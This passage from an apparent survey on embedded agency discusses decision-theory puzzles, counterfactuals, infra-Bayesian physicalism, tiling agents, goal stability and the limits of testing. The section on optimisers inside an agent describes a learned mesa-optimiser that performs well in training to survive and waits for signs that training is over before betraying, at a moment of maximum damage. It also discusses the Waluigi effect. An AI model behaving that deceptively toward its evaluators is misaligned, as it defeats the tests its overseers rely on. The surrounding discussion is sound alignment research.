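4. `A` does not output 10. In logic, an "if–then" sentence with a false "if" part is true whatever follows, so the second half of $P$ is also true.
5. A proof of $P$ would therefore make $P$ true. This argument uses only the text of the two programs, so the formal system can prove it too.
6. By Löb's theorem, the system proves $P$. The agent finds the proof and takes 5.

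Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof, although it contains no mistake. "If I take the 10, I get 0" and "if I take the 10, I get 10" are both true of this agent in the only sense available in the logic. A longer search would not help, because it would find the same proof. An agent that learns from experience can get stuck in a similar way, as AIXI can with a badly chosen universal machine.

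The example is slightly contrived, because 10 is the default and a proof can only move the agent to 5. A fairer agent would accept any proof about what the two actions lead to and take whichever looked better. If it tried short proofs first, it would take 10, because the genuine proof is very short. But this depends on the world being simple. If someone replaces `U` with a program that behaves identically but is harder to analyse, the genuine proof gets longer. The spurious proof barely grows, because it bypasses the complicated part, so the agent finds it first.

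### Supposing something impossible

To see its mistake, an agent that takes 5 would have to consider what would happen if its program output 10, which the program cannot do. Most theories of counterfactuals were not made for impossible suppositions. In the standard theory of Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis, "if $\varphi$ were true, $\psi$ would be" holds when $\psi$ is true in the closest possible worlds where $\varphi$ is true. If there are no such worlds, the sentence is trivially true. *Stratified Counterpossible Logic* (Huang and Wen, 2026) gives an example: since squaring the circle is impossible, the standard theory makes it true that if the philosopher Thomas Hobbes had squared the circle, sick children in Afghanistan would have been cured. Like the conditional in the spurious proof, this one is true only because its "if" clause cannot be.

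Huang and Wen add worlds in which logic fails. Their models have a set $N$ of worlds that obey classical logic and a set $I$ of worlds that need not. A selection function $f(w,\varphi)$ picks the worlds to consider when someone in world $w$ supposes that $\varphi$ is true. With $[\psi]$ for the set of worlds where $\psi$ is true, the counterfactual holds at $w$ when

$$f(w,\varphi)\subseteq[\psi]$$

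The set $N$ includes worlds that break a metaphysical law but not a logical one, such as a world in which gold has atomic number 50. One can therefore reason in the ordinary way about whether such gold would be a metal. In $I$, each sentence has a truth value, but no rules connect the truth values of different sentences.

In this logic, "if `A` output 10, `U` would output 0" is no longer automatically true, but neither is "if `A` output 10, `U` would output 10". If the modeller treats the supposition as logically impossible, the selected worlds may lie in $I$, where `U` might output anything. If the modeller treats it as merely contrary to a deeper necessity, the selected worlds obey logic, but facts that were necessary before, possibly including the text of `U`, need not hold in them. In both cases, the right answer depends on $f$, which the modeller supplies.

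*A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) describes a rule for making this selection in causal models. Each variable has an equation that computes it from its causes. To suppose that a variable has some value, one deletes its equation and writes the value wherever the variable appears in the other equations. The variable's causes stay as they were. In the two programs, this means replacing `A()` in the text of `U` with 10 or 5. `U` then returns whichever number was substituted, so the agent takes the 10, without searching for proofs or dividing by zero.

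This rule requires knowing where the agent appears in `U`. Suppose the value `U` returns depends on `B()`, a copy of the agent's program under another name. Replacing `A()` changes nothing in `U`, so both options seem to yield the same value.

### Uncertainty and exploration

People often suggest that an agent is never quite certain what it will do, because its hardware might fail. This uncertainty makes the conditional probabilities well defined, but often not sensible. An agent that is 95% sure it faces the five-and-ten problem can still carry out the spurious proof within that 95%.

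Demski and Garrabrant also describe an agent that almost always takes the left path and would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. Suppose the left path is worth 5, and the right path is worth 10 to a working agent but only 1 to a damaged one. The agent believes that if it goes right, it is almost certainly damaged, so it expects about 1 from going right and 5 from going left. It therefore goes left, which makes its belief about itself correct.

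Another remedy, known as epsilon-exploration, is to make the agent try each action occasionally. The agent would then find out that the right path is worth 10. It must not be able to predict when it will explore, because otherwise it could treat exploration as a special case and learn nothing about its ordinary choices. One way to prevent such predictions is to make the agent take a different action whenever it becomes too sure of its next one.

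Exploration works if similar choices recur and an action has the same results whether the agent takes it at random or as its normal behavior. The results can differ when others predict what the agent will do. Demski and Garrabrant give the example of an agent applying for a job as a security guard. The interviewer is an excellent judge of character, or can read the agent's source code, and wants someone who would not steal even if they could get away with it. The interviewer may fail to predict a theft that happens only as a random experiment, or may see no point in punishing it. The agent may therefore learn from its experiments that stealing is worthwhile. But if it adopts stealing as its normal behavior, the interviewer will predict this and not hire it.

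The same problem presumably affects any theory in which agents learn the value of their options by testing them, including bounded inductive rationality.

### Causal and evidential rules over a lifetime

In Everitt and colleagues' model, the environment has a hidden state $s$ that contains information about the agent and influences both its actions and its percepts. The agent's model $\mu$ therefore assigns probabilities to the agent's own actions. To avoid division by zero, $\mu$ must give every action a nonzero probability in every hidden state. The agent's policy is deterministic, so its model of itself is always slightly wrong.

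Their main example is Newcomb's problem. An agent can take an opaque box alone or take both it and a transparent box containing \$1,000. A reliable predictor has already put \$1,000,000 in the opaque box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box, and left it empty otherwise. Suppose the predictor is wrong 1% of the time, and the agent initially thinks the opaque box is equally likely to be full or empty.

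- An evidential agent treats its choice as evidence about the box. It expects 0.99 × \$1,000,000 = \$990,000 from taking one box and 0.01 × \$1,001,000 + 0.99 × \$1,000 = \$11,000 from taking both.
- A causal agent leaves the probability that the box is full at one half. It expects \$500,000 from taking one box and \$501,000 from taking both.

With these payoffs, an evidential agent takes one box even if the predictor is less accurate, as long as it is right more than 50.05% of the time. Everitt and colleagues think problems with this structure are fairly common, since employers try to predict whether employees will be trustworthy, and a predictor of an AI system may be able to read the system's code.

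The toxoplasmosis problem favors the causal agent. A parasite makes people ill and also attracts them to cats. Someone offers the agent a kitten, which would be pleasant to pet. The evidential agent refuses, because petting the kitten would be evidence that the agent has the parasite. The causal agent pets the kitten, because petting it cannot cause an infection.

When there are many choices to make, evidential decision theory splits into two rules. The *action-evidential* rule updates beliefs about $s$ on the next action only, while the *policy-evidential* rule updates them on everything the agent would do for the rest of its life. With $h$ for the history so far, $a_t$ for the next action and $\pi_{t:m}$ for the policy from now until the end of the agent's life, the three rules use these beliefs about the hidden state:

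$$\underbrace{\mu(s\mid h,a_t)}_{\text{action-evidential}}\qquad \underbrace{\mu(s\mid h,\pi_{t:m})}_{\text{policy-evidential}}\qquad \underbrace{\mu(s\mid h)}_{\text{causal}}$$

Causal decision theory does not split in this way, because an intervention on a future action gives no evidence about the present. Everitt and colleagues implemented all three rules and ran them on five problems.

| Problem | Action-evidential | Policy-evidential | Causal |
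|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb | one box | one box | both boxes |
| Newcomb with a contract | don't sign, one box | don't sign, one box | sign, one box |
| Newcomb with a chance to look | don't look, one box | don't look, one box | indifferent to looking, both boxes |
| Toxoplasmosis | don't pet | don't pet | pet |
| Toxoplasmosis with a doctor | see doctor, don't pet | skip doctor, don't pet | see doctor, pet |

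The contract costs \$300,000 and obliges the agent to pay \$2,000 if it takes both boxes. The causal agent signs if it can do so before the prediction, because the contract makes taking both boxes unprofitable, which causes the predictor to fill the opaque box. The causal agent therefore pays \$300,000 to commit itself to taking only the opaque box, which the evidential agents do without a contract.

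The evidential agents also have a weakness when they can look into the opaque box. They avoid looking, because they would take both boxes once they had seen the contents.

The doctor can test for the parasite and remove it, for a fee. The policy-evidential agent knows it would not pet a kitten if it met one, takes this as evidence that it is healthy, and skips the doctor. The action-evidential agent draws that conclusion only when it meets a kitten, so it sees the doctor first.

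Everitt and colleagues judge a decision rule by whether the agent using it gets the most utility. By this standard, causal decision theory does badly in the Newcomb problems and evidential decision theory does badly in the toxoplasmosis problems, so neither is the final answer.

The causal rule also depends on a choice the modeller makes. Two models can give identical probabilities to all actions and percepts, yet one treats some uncertainty as a hidden state and the other as randomness in the environment. Evidential agents act the same in both models, but a causal agent may not, because its rule becomes the action-evidential one when there is only one possible hidden state. Everitt and colleagues know of no general principle for deciding what belongs in the hidden state. They also acknowledge that none of their agents models itself as part of the environment. If an agent plays against its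 own source code, its opponent's choice must match its own, but a causal graph leaves out this link because it is logical rather than causal.

### Choosing a policy in advance

An agent that others can predict may learn what they predicted. If it would act as predicted whatever the prediction was, the predictor can control it by choosing which prediction to reveal. But the agent's policy, meaning how it would respond to each prediction, determines which predictions can come true. The agent therefore gains by choosing that policy well, which is an argument for choosing whole policies instead of single actions.

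Demski and Garrabrant describe a card game in which Alice receives a card that is equally likely to be high or low, and she may show it to Bob. Bob then states a probability $p$ that the card is high, and Alice loses $p^2$ dollars. Bob also faces a penalty, which is smallest on average if he states his true belief. He is good at reasoning about Alice.

Suppose Alice has a low card. Showing it seems right, because Bob then says 0 and she loses nothing. But if she always shows low cards, Bob can infer that a hidden card is high. She then loses a dollar whenever her card is high, for an average loss of 50 cents. If she never shows her card, Bob always says ½, and she loses 25 cents every time.

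A compromise doesn't help. If Alice shows a low card with probability $q$, Bob's belief on seeing no card is $1/(2-q)$, and her average loss is

$$\tfrac12\cdot\frac{1}{(2-q)^2}+\tfrac12(1-q)\cdot\frac{1}{(2-q)^2}=\frac{1}{2(2-q)}$$

This rises from 25 cents at $q=0$ to 50 cents at $q=1$, so it is best never to show the card.

*Updateless decision theory*, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, makes Alice keep her card hidden even after she has seen that it is low. An updateless agent does whatever its earlier self would have committed to. In its simplest form, the agent picks the policy with the highest expected utility according to its original beliefs $P$ about possible worlds $w$, and then follows it without choosing again:

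$$\pi^*=\arg\max_\pi\sum_w P(w)\,U(w,\pi)$$

*Functional decision theory*, which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares set out in 2017, treats a choice as the output of a mathematical function. The agent considers what would happen if that function had a different output wherever anything computes it. When the world pays according to `B()`, a copy of the agent's program, changing the function's output changes the output of `B()` too, and the agent takes the 10. In Newcomb's problem, it takes one box if the predictor runs the same function. It presumably also pets the kitten, since the parasite does not run the agent's decision procedure.

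Both theories require an account of how the world would differ if the agent's program had a different output, which again means supposing something impossible. An exact copy of the agent should presumably change along with it, while something only slightly similar should hardly change at all. Demski and Garrabrant have no account of what should happen for degrees of similarity between these. Everitt and colleagues noted in 2015 that no one had yet explicitly formalised updateless decision theory.

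Updateless decision theory also assumes that the earlier self could foresee every situation. Suppose Alice commits to a policy for high and low cards and then draws a joker, which her policy does not cover. A Bayesian with every possibility in its prior never faces this problem, but an agent smaller than its world has to think of new possibilities over time, so its earlier self did not know enough to make all its decisions in advance. If it decides afresh whenever it thinks of something new, it loses the advantage of having committed. Finding an updateless theory for agents that are uncertain about logic remains an open problem.

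### Finding one's own program in the world

*Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (Kosoy and Appel, 2021) begins with the agent's beliefs, and specifically with a defect in dualistic hypotheses. The laws of physics describe particles and fields, not what a particular camera will record. A dualistic agent therefore has to add "bridge rules" that connect physics to its own observations and actions, and these rules are probably more complex than the laws themselves.

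This leads the agent to some strange beliefs. If someone throws a towel over its camera, every pixel goes black, which is very simple to describe in terms of the agent's observations. The hypothesis that the constants of nature change whenever this happens is therefore only slightly more complex than ordinary physics, and the agent takes it seriously. In terms of particles, a covered camera is nothing special, and a law that singled it out would be very contrived.

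Kosoy explained the alternative on Filan's podcast, in *14 - Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022). The agent's hypotheses describe the universe from a bird's-eye view, and the agent knows its own source code. It searches each hypothetical universe for places where that code is running and expects to observe the inputs the code receives there. It can more or less ignore a universe in which its code never runs.

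The formal version has three parts.

- $\Gamma$ is a set of *computational universes*. Each one gives an output for every program on a finite list, and many of these outputs are wrong, which allows the agent to be uncertain about mathematics.
- $\Phi$ is a set of physical states. Different hypotheses can use different sets.
- $\Theta$ is a hypothesis about how the two are related. It is a set of probability distributions over pairs of a computational universe and a physical state, and the agent judges each policy by its worst case in the set.

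The *bridge transform* turns $\Theta$ into beliefs about which programs the physical world runs. It adds a set $\alpha$ of computational universes that the physical facts do not distinguish. Ogren (2025), in *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, gives the example of 7 × 9. If every member of $\alpha$ gives 63, the physical world has computed the product. If one member gives 16 and another gives 42, nothing in the physical world depends on the answer, so nobody has worked it out on a calculator or arranged 63 objects in a grid.

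Some cases fall in between. Suppose a program outputs 0 or 1, and a lamp is on with probability 0.9 if the output is 1 and 0.2 if it is 0. The two distributions over the lamp's states overlap by 0.2 for "on" and 0.1 for "off". Kosoy and Appel prove that the probability that the world is not running the program is at most the total overlap, 0.3.

#### How the agent compares policies

The agent identifies itself with a program $G$, where $G(h)$ is its action after history $h$. To evaluate a policy, it keeps only the possibilities in which $G$ outputs what the policy prescribes, and finds the worst expected loss among them. In the five-and-ten problem, a suitable hypothesis would allow two possibilities: $G$ outputs 5 and the agent gets \$5, or $G$ outputs 10 and the agent gets \$10. The policy of taking the 5 then yields \$5 and the policy of taking the 10 yields \$10, so the agent takes the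 10. This method also accounts for any copies of the agent, because they run $G$ too.

The agent avoids dividing by zero because the theory keeps it from forming definite beliefs about what it will do, so it does not assign a probability to its own action. Kosoy, replying to a reader, argued that this is essential because a Bayesian hypothesis about the agent's behavior rules out most policies in advance. No possibilities are consistent with a policy that has been ruled out, and having none left counts as a perfect outcome in the theory, called "Nirvana".

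Kosoy and Appel depart from updateless decision theory in one respect. An updateless agent would choose its program's output for every history, including those in which someone runs a copy of it with fake memories. Kosoy and Appel think an agent has to trust its memory in order to learn, so in their definition, which they call tentative, a policy determines $G$'s output only on histories whose earlier steps the world has actually run.

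#### The monotonicity principle

The bridge transform puts an upper bound on the probability that a program is *not* running, but never on the probability that it is running. Kosoy and Appel explain that a closer look at the world might always reveal small details that depend on the program. This is a problem for an agent that dislikes some computation, for example because it amounts to suffering. Suppose the agent loses 1 if the world runs the program connected to the lamp. In the worst case, the world is certain to run it, so the worst-case loss is 1, and it would still be 1 if the lamp had nothing to do with the program.

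The theory therefore only works for preferences that obey a *monotonicity principle*, under which running more computations never makes things worse. For a selfish agent, death is then the worst possible outcome, and extra copies of itself are never bad. In the loss function that Kosoy and Appel construct for such an agent, only its best-off copy counts. More generally, no world can be worse than no world at all, and adding a separate world full of misery never makes things worse.

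A reader objected that people can easily imagine outcomes worse than death and asked how the theory could describe them. Kosoy said she did not know. She and Appel had suggested several possibilities, including that people are not perfect physicalists, that the formalism is wrong, or that one should accept the principle. In a later review of the post, Kosoy called this the strongest objection to the theory and wrote that every solution she knew required "biting a strange philosophical bullet".

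Ogren's revision removes the principle. Its *conservative* bridge transform starts from the beliefs under which the world runs as few programs as the physics allows. In the lamp example, the worst-case loss for the agent that dislikes the program falls from 1 to 0.7, so the agent can now distinguish this world from one in which the program certainly runs. Kosoy and Appel considered a similar repair in 2021 but warned that a more detailed description of the world would then no longer reliably sharpen the agent's beliefs about which programs are running, which they expected to make learning harder.

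Ogren argues that the theory handles embedded agency by default, because the agent's body is just another part of the universe. This explains well where the agent is, but it is less convincing about limited agents, since the 2021 version leaves open the computational cost of the bridge transform. That version also covers only finite sets of states and programs, and has no regret bounds like those for infra-Bayesian bandits. *Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, which extends the theory to quantum physics, still describes the framework as "somewhat tentative". In 2022, Kosoy told Filan that she had no good solution yet for several agents that reason about each other's source code.

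### Whether there are correct counterfactuals

All these remedies require someone to supply part of the answer, such as a selection function, a causal graph or a rule about what counts as a copy. This suggests that modellers choose their counterfactuals and that none are correct.

Demski and Garrabrant take this view seriously. The right answer to the five-and-ten problem seems obvious to us because we are outside it. We described a world with a gap for the agent, so when one agent did badly, we could try another in its place. Separating the agent from the rest of the world in this way is most of the difficulty, and the agent cannot do it by observation because it never sees how the world would respond to a different agent.

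*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* makes the modeller's choice explicit. Classical game theory assumes that if one player changed its policy, the others would keep theirs. This can be wrong when the players' policies are related, for example because the players run the same program. Meulemans and colleagues therefore include these relations in the description of the game and define an *embedded equilibrium*, in which every agent's policy is a best response given those relations. Mutual cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma played once is such an equilibrium under suitable relations, but the agents and the modeller have to agree on the relations first.

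Demski and Garrabrant reply that calling counterfactuals subjective does not explain how anything makes good decisions. People have no trouble taking the ten dollars. Someone who knows they will take the ten might predict something absurd if asked to imagine taking the five, such as that they would have to be blind. This does no harm because taking the five still looks worse. The formal agent makes equally absurd predictions about taking the ten, so it keeps taking the five. Something in human decision-making prevents this mistake, but nobody has yet described it formally.

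This reply shows that some ways of choosing counterfactuals are worse than others, even judged by the agent's own goals, though it does not establish that every counterfactual has one correct answer. An engineer who builds an agent for a known task can choose the counterfactuals in advance and test the results from outside, but an agent that meets new situations or designs other agents has to choose them itself.

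## Trusting changed versions of the agent and its own parts

An agent that can rewrite itself or build a successor has to rely on choices it cannot foresee. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013), in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*, studied agents whose decision systems approve the construction of very similar agents with similar goals. They called this *tiling* because the pattern repeats from one agent to the next. Their Vingean Principle requires a theory of such agents to let an agent trust its successor because of the successor's general properties, without knowing in advance what the successor will do. The most direct way to meet this requirement with formal proofs fails.

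### The Löbian obstacle

Suppose an agent acts only when its proof system $T$ proves that the action is safe. It considers building a faster successor that follows the same rule with the same system, and reasons as follows:

1. The successor will take an action $b$ only if it finds a proof in $T$ that $b$ is safe. The agent can prove this by reading the successor's code.
2. Whatever $T$ proves is true.
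3. Whatever the successor does is therefore safe.

The trouble is in step 2. Since the agent relies only on proofs in $T$, the system $T$ itself would have to prove, for every action $b$,

$$\square\,\text{safe}(b)\to\text{safe}(b)$$

By Löb's theorem, which also produces the spurious proof in the five-and-ten problem, $T$ then proves that $b$ is safe. This applies to every action, including blowing up the laboratory. If $T$ can also prove that blowing up the laboratory is unsafe, $T$ is inconsistent.

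The agent can still rely on $T$ when it already has a proof that $b$ is safe, because it can act on that proof directly. It needs step 2 only for proofs that nobody has found yet, which are the ones a cleverer successor will use. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem covers a special case. If "0 = 1" replaces "$b$ is safe", the formula means that $T$ never proves 0 = 1, which a consistent system of this kind cannot prove about itself. Limiting the length of proofs does not remove the obstacle, because a version of Löb's theorem also holds for bounded reasoners.

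### Successors with weaker logic

One simple repair is to give each successor a weaker proof system. Let $T_0$ be arithmetic together with what the agent knows about the world. Let $T_1$ be $T_0$ plus the assumption that whatever $T_0$ proves is true, and let $T_2$ be $T_1$ plus the same assumption about $T_1$. Each system includes this assumption only about systems below it, so Löb's theorem does not apply.

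- Agent A uses $T_2$. It can approve agent B, which acts only on proofs in $T_1$, because $T_2$ assumes that those proofs are correct.
- B can approve agent C, which acts only on proofs in $T_0$.
- C cannot approve any successor unless it checks the successor's actions one by one.

The chain ends after two handovers. Starting from $T_{100}$ would allow a hundred, but every successor would still be able to prove less than its maker. C is supposed to be the most intelligent of the three agents, but it has the weakest logic. An agent that never builds a successor has the same problem, since it would use up a level each time it renewed its trust in its later self.

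A chain of trust with no bottom level never runs out, but it can lead to the *procrastination paradox*. Suppose an agent has to press a button once, on any day it likes. Each day it concludes that its future self will press the button tomorrow, so it does nothing, and the button never gets pressed. Demski and Garrabrant describe a choice between agents that trust their own reasoning and are inconsistent, and agents that trust their later selves without reason and procrastinate forever.

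Researchers have found some approaches between the two. In *parametric polymorphism*, the agent's proofs refer to its level by a symbol κ, and it trusts successors one level down, whatever κ may be. According to a comment on *Tiling agents with transfinite parametric polymorphism*, such an agent never learns anything about κ, so it can always build another agent like itself. The same comment ranks the agents that provably tile, none of which looks for the best plan. Satisficers, which accept any plan that is good enough, come first, followed by "meliorizers", which accept any plan that improves on a fallback. Soares (2014), in *Tiling agents in causal graphs*, simplified the conditions under which a meliorizer can tile, but it must still be able to prove some basic facts about its environment. *Working through a small tiling result* (2025) describes a toy program that accepts provably safe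 successors but fails to prove itself safe. A small change to its rule restores its trust in itself.

### Trust between agents that maximise expected utility

Stuart Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning, but he did not prove that any probabilistic agent tiles. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) sketch tiling proofs for updateless decision theory. They define trust between an agent at one moment and an agent at another: the first trusts the second if, given the chance, it would not prefer to modify it. Causal decision theory fails this standard in Newcomb's problem, where a causal agent will pay for a contract that binds its later self.

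Their easiest theorem concerns an agent that chooses its whole policy at once. Suppose a robot could rewire its circuits with a soldering iron so that it will turn left tomorrow. It could instead pretend to solder and then turn left tomorrow. If the results depend only on outward behavior, the two plans are equally good, so the robot never strictly prefers to modify itself. Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying because the agent decides everything in a single calculation and never has to trust a later decision.

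An earlier version of updateless decision theory chooses one action at a time, which is more realistic but can lead to bad choices. In one example, an agent presses a red or a green button, forgets which, and chooses again, knowing that this is the second time. It gets \$10 for two greens, \$5 for two reds and nothing for a mixture. If it assigns probability $q$ to having pressed green the first time, its expected payoff in dollars is $10q$ for green and $5(1-q)$ for red, so it presses red whenever $q$ is below one third. Such an agent could gain by rewriting itself to coordinate its choices.

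The main theorem therefore assumes that the agent has no coordination problems of this kind. It also limits each self-modification to changing one response in one other situation. Let $a$ be the modifying action, $\hat a$ its outward imitation, and $x$ the response that $a$ would force. In a simplified form, the argument is

$$\mathbb{E}[u\mid a]=\mathbb{E}[u\mid\hat a,\,x]\;\le\;\max_y\mathbb{E}[u\mid\hat a,\,y]\;\le\;\mathbb{E}[u\mid\hat a,\,\text{own rule}]=\mathbb{E}[u\mid\hat a]$$

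The equality on the left means that forcing a response is worth as much as choosing it freely. The next step holds because no response is worth more than the best one, $y$. The agent must then expect its own decision rule to do at least as well as $y$. It already knows that it will follow its rule, so conditioning on this changes nothing. The modification is therefore worth no more than pretending to make it.

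The agent follows the Vingean Principle in that it does not need to know which response its rule will pick, but it must know, or overestimate, how good that response will be. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is, and admit that needing this knowledge comes close to breaking the principle.

The assumption that only outward behavior matters is a more serious limitation for embedded agents. Demski and colleagues call a decision problem unfair if it punishes an agent for the details of how it thinks. But in the box with the thermometer, the heat of the agent's thinking destroys the prizes, and the first of the eight requirements covers such cases. The theorem also does not cover real improvements, such as a faster processor or a better learning method, because its modifications only force responses that the agent could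 have chosen anyway. An agent that satisfied the theorem would have no reason to tamper with itself, but it would still not know how to judge a more intelligent successor.

#### Agents that cannot work everything out

Dropping the assumption that agents can work everything out is harder. A reflective oracle answers questions about programs that may consult it, so agents with access to one can reason about each other in detail. *Seeking Collaborators*, a call for work on tiling, objects that this makes trust too easy, because anyone can trust an agent if they can anticipate everything it does.

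Demski and colleagues would rather start from logical induction. But an updateless agent acts on its earliest beliefs, and a logical inductor's earliest beliefs can be almost anything. The agent should therefore use what it learns later without giving up the advantages of commitment.

They illustrate the aim with a predictor that flips a coin. On heads, it asks the agent for \$10. On tails, it pays \$100 if the agent would have handed over the \$10 on heads. The coin may be biased, and the agent has seen some practice flips. If the predictor considers only what the agent would do after those particular flips, the agent should estimate the bias from them and pay if the chance of heads is below 10/11. If the predictor averages over all the practice flips the agent might have seen, the agent should ignore the ones it saw. An ordinary updateless agent handles both cases correctly. Nobody has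 yet shown how to get the same behavior when the new information comes from thinking, partly because it is unclear what should count as an observation.

According to his mentor profile at MATS, a research fellowship, Demski now gives less priority to perfecting decision theory. He models human scientific and philosophical progress as one logical inductor and the progress of AI as another, and asks when the first should trust the second.

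### Keeping the same goal

A theory of self-change must also explain whether an agent will keep its goal. This depends on which utility function the agent uses to judge the future. Suppose an agent has utility function $u$ and could replace it with one that gives every outcome the maximum score of 1. If it keeps $u$, it expects an outcome worth 0.8 according to $u$. If it replaces $u$, it will stop trying, and the outcome will be worth 0.1 according to $u$.

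- An agent that judges each future by the utility function it will have at that time compares 0.8 with 1 and replaces its goal.
- An agent that judges by its present function, and predicts how it would behave after the change, compares 0.8 with 0.1 and keeps its goal.
- An agent that judges by its present function but assumes it will go on choosing as before, whatever happens to its code, sees 0.8 either way and may change its goal by accident. AIXI has this weakness, because its formula assumes that it will keep maximising.

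An agent that judges changes to itself by its present utility function $u$, and predicts their effects correctly, has no reason to change its goal if two assumptions hold. A later self with $u$ will choose whatever is best according to $u$, so a later self with a different function cannot do better by that standard. The first assumption is that the world responds only to the agent's actions. If someone offered a large enough payment for changing the goal itself, the agent would accept. The second is that the later self can find the best action. A limited agent may do better by aiming at something else, as a tennis player may win more points by thinking about footwork than about winning.

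A stable goal also doesn't ensure that an agent keeps its safeguards. Demski and Garrabrant discuss the *quantilizer*, an agent that limits how hard it optimises by picking at random from, say, the best 1% of a range of actions that its designers trust on average. If the designers overestimate the actions in the full range by $c$ on average, they overestimate the action it picks by at most $100c$ on average. But this limit is part of how the agent chooses, not part of its utility function, so the agent has no particular reason to build it into a successor.

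Hibbard (2015), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, considers it difficult to prove that an AI system will keep to its designers' intentions as it and humanity evolve. He proposes agents that model themselves and suggests designers estimate and minimise the probability of failure instead of trying to prove that it is zero.

### Optimisers inside an agent

An agent's parts can work against it even if nobody changes the agent. Demski and Garrabrant give three reasons a designer might end up with such parts.

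An agent has to break large tasks into smaller goals. A house-building agent might create a part that designs stairs, and this part should care about stairs only as parts of houses. But a part that understood everything about houses would be a second house-building agent, and dividing the task would save no work. The agent therefore needs a way to direct each part towards the overall goal without giving it the whole goal. But a part whose instructions are simpler than the real goal may learn to convince the rest of the agent that it is doing its job without actually doing it.

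Search is the hardest reason to design away. Writing a program that searches for a good translation system is easier than writing the system itself. If the search is rich enough, the program it finds may also be an optimiser, meaning that it does substantial work to find things that score highly on some objective. Demski and Garrabrant call the original search the *base optimiser* and the program it finds a *mesa-optimiser*. They credit Hubinger and colleagues' 2019 paper on learned optimisation with the detailed account of the problem.

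The base optimiser and the program it finds may have different objectives. If the base optimiser selects for making pizza, the program may aim to knead dough and chop ingredients. Such an objective must have helped to make pizza in the cases the search tried, or the search would have rejected the program. It is also likely to be simpler than the original, since a program that repeated the whole search would be no use. The objectives can therefore agree throughout training and differ when circumstances change. In the standard example, evolution selected organisms for reproduction, but people want many other things, and some of them understand evolution well enough to manipulate it.

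A capable mesa-optimiser might also realise that a search is judging it. It could then do well on the tests to survive and wait for signs that training is over. Demski and Garrabrant doubt that it would help to fake the end of training repeatedly so that the program never knows when the real end has come. They argue that training normally ensures good results only on average, and that a single betrayal can come when it does the most damage.

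### What testing can establish

Demski and Garrabrant use a toy problem to show the limits of testing. Someone wants a program that only ever prints 1, and a single 0 would be a catastrophe. They cannot understand code, so they can only run the program and watch. Among programs of length $L$ that eventually print 0, let $BB(L)$ be the longest time any of them takes to print its first 0. A tester who has watched a program of length $L$ for longer than $BB(L)$ without seeing a 0 knows that it is safe. After a shorter test, at least one program of that length would have passed so far but will still print a 0.

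$BB(L)$ is a form of the Busy Beaver function, which grows faster than any computable function. For Turing machines with two symbols, the longest run that eventually stops takes 107 steps with four states and 47,176,870 steps with five. If someone could calculate an upper limit for $BB(L)$, they could find out whether a given program of length $L$ ever prints 0 by running it for that long, but Alan Turing's work on the halting problem shows that no general method for this exists. Testers therefore have no general way to calculate how long to test programs of a given length.

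Averaging over programs does not help. Even if only one program of length $L$ takes a long time to fail and all the others are easy cases, the average time needed is roughly $BB(L)/2^L$, which still grows faster than any computable function. Short programs have less room for a hidden exception, and fast ones have less time to compute a plan for betrayal, but neither restriction removes the problem.

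This is a worst-case result that depends on the tester wanting certainty about an arbitrary program with unlimited memory. It does not estimate how often a search finds programs that turn bad. A real computer has limited memory, so the necessary test has a finite length that is easy to calculate, though running it is rarely practical. For example, a program with 100 bits of memory and no input must repeat an earlier state within $2^{100}$ steps, which is more than $10^{30}$. A tester who watched that long would know everything the program will ever do.

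The assumption that the tester cannot understand code matters most. Anyone can see that the program "print 1, repeat" is safe. Turing's result rules out an inspection method that works for every program, but developers do not need one, because they can refuse to use any program they cannot verify. The Busy Beaver argument leaves open whether a search can produce programs that are both useful and possible to verify. Demski and Garrabrant note that the results of machine learning are often difficult to analyse.

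### Agents made of agents

A theory of internal conflict needs a way to describe an agent whose parts are also agents. *Hierarchical Agency* argues that nobody has a good mathematical formalism for this, and asks for one in which the whole and its parts are the same kind of object. A formalism in which several agents vote and produce a contract would not meet this requirement, because a contract is not an agent. A formalism that meets it is *scale-free*, meaning that it applies in the same way at every level.

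Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2025), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, meet it by treating every agent as a probability distribution over outcomes. An agent gives high probability to the outcomes it favors, and its utility for an outcome $o$ is $\log P_i(o)$. To combine agents, they multiply the distributions, with weights $\beta_i$ that sum to one, and rescale:

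$$P(o)\propto\prod_i P_i(o)^{\beta_i}$$

The result is another distribution, and so another agent. A part benefits from joining if its expected utility is higher under $P$ than under its own distribution. The example below has two parts with equal weights. Both mainly want to eat, but one would otherwise sleep and the other play.

| Distribution | Eat | Sleep | Play | Each part's expected utility |
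|---|---|---|---|---|
| One part alone | 80% | 19% | 1% | −0.54 |
| The other part alone | 80% | 1% | 19% | −0.54 |
| Combined by multiplying | 90.2% | 4.9% | 4.9% | −0.51 |
| Combined by averaging | 80% | 10% | 10% | −0.81 |

Multiplying helps both parts because it favors what they agree on. Lee and colleagues prove that averaging can't help one part without harming another. The same is true of multiplying when there are only two possible outcomes. The combined probability of an outcome then lies between the two parts' probabilities, so both could gain only if the part with the lower probability for that outcome favored it and the part with the higher probability favored the alternative, which is impossible.

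They also prove that for some sets of agents, no choice of weights benefits every agent, and that an agent may benefit from joining a group while one of its own parts loses. The second result matters for a scale-free theory because harmony at one level does not guarantee harmony at the level below.

This definition of benefit is open to question, however. Under this utility, every agent would do best if its favorite outcome were certain. In the example, each part could raise its expected utility by eating more often, without combining. Some of the gain from combining therefore comes from correcting a distribution that was not the best one for the part.

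Lee and colleagues apply the theory to the "Waluigi effect", in which training a language model to be helpful can make it easier to elicit the opposite. They show that if one friendly component gains weight, the other friendly components lose none, and the overall distribution hardly changes, then some opposed component must also gain weight. This follows almost from arithmetic, since something has to cancel the first increase. They add that their components need not correspond to any identifiable circuit or persona in a real model.

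The theory is precise but covers only a single step with a finite list of outcomes. Its parts do not predict or bargain with one another. In the main results, a part's beliefs and preferences are the same distribution, so the theory cannot represent a part that pursues goals fooling a part that forms beliefs, which is the fault in the test for the seventh requirement.

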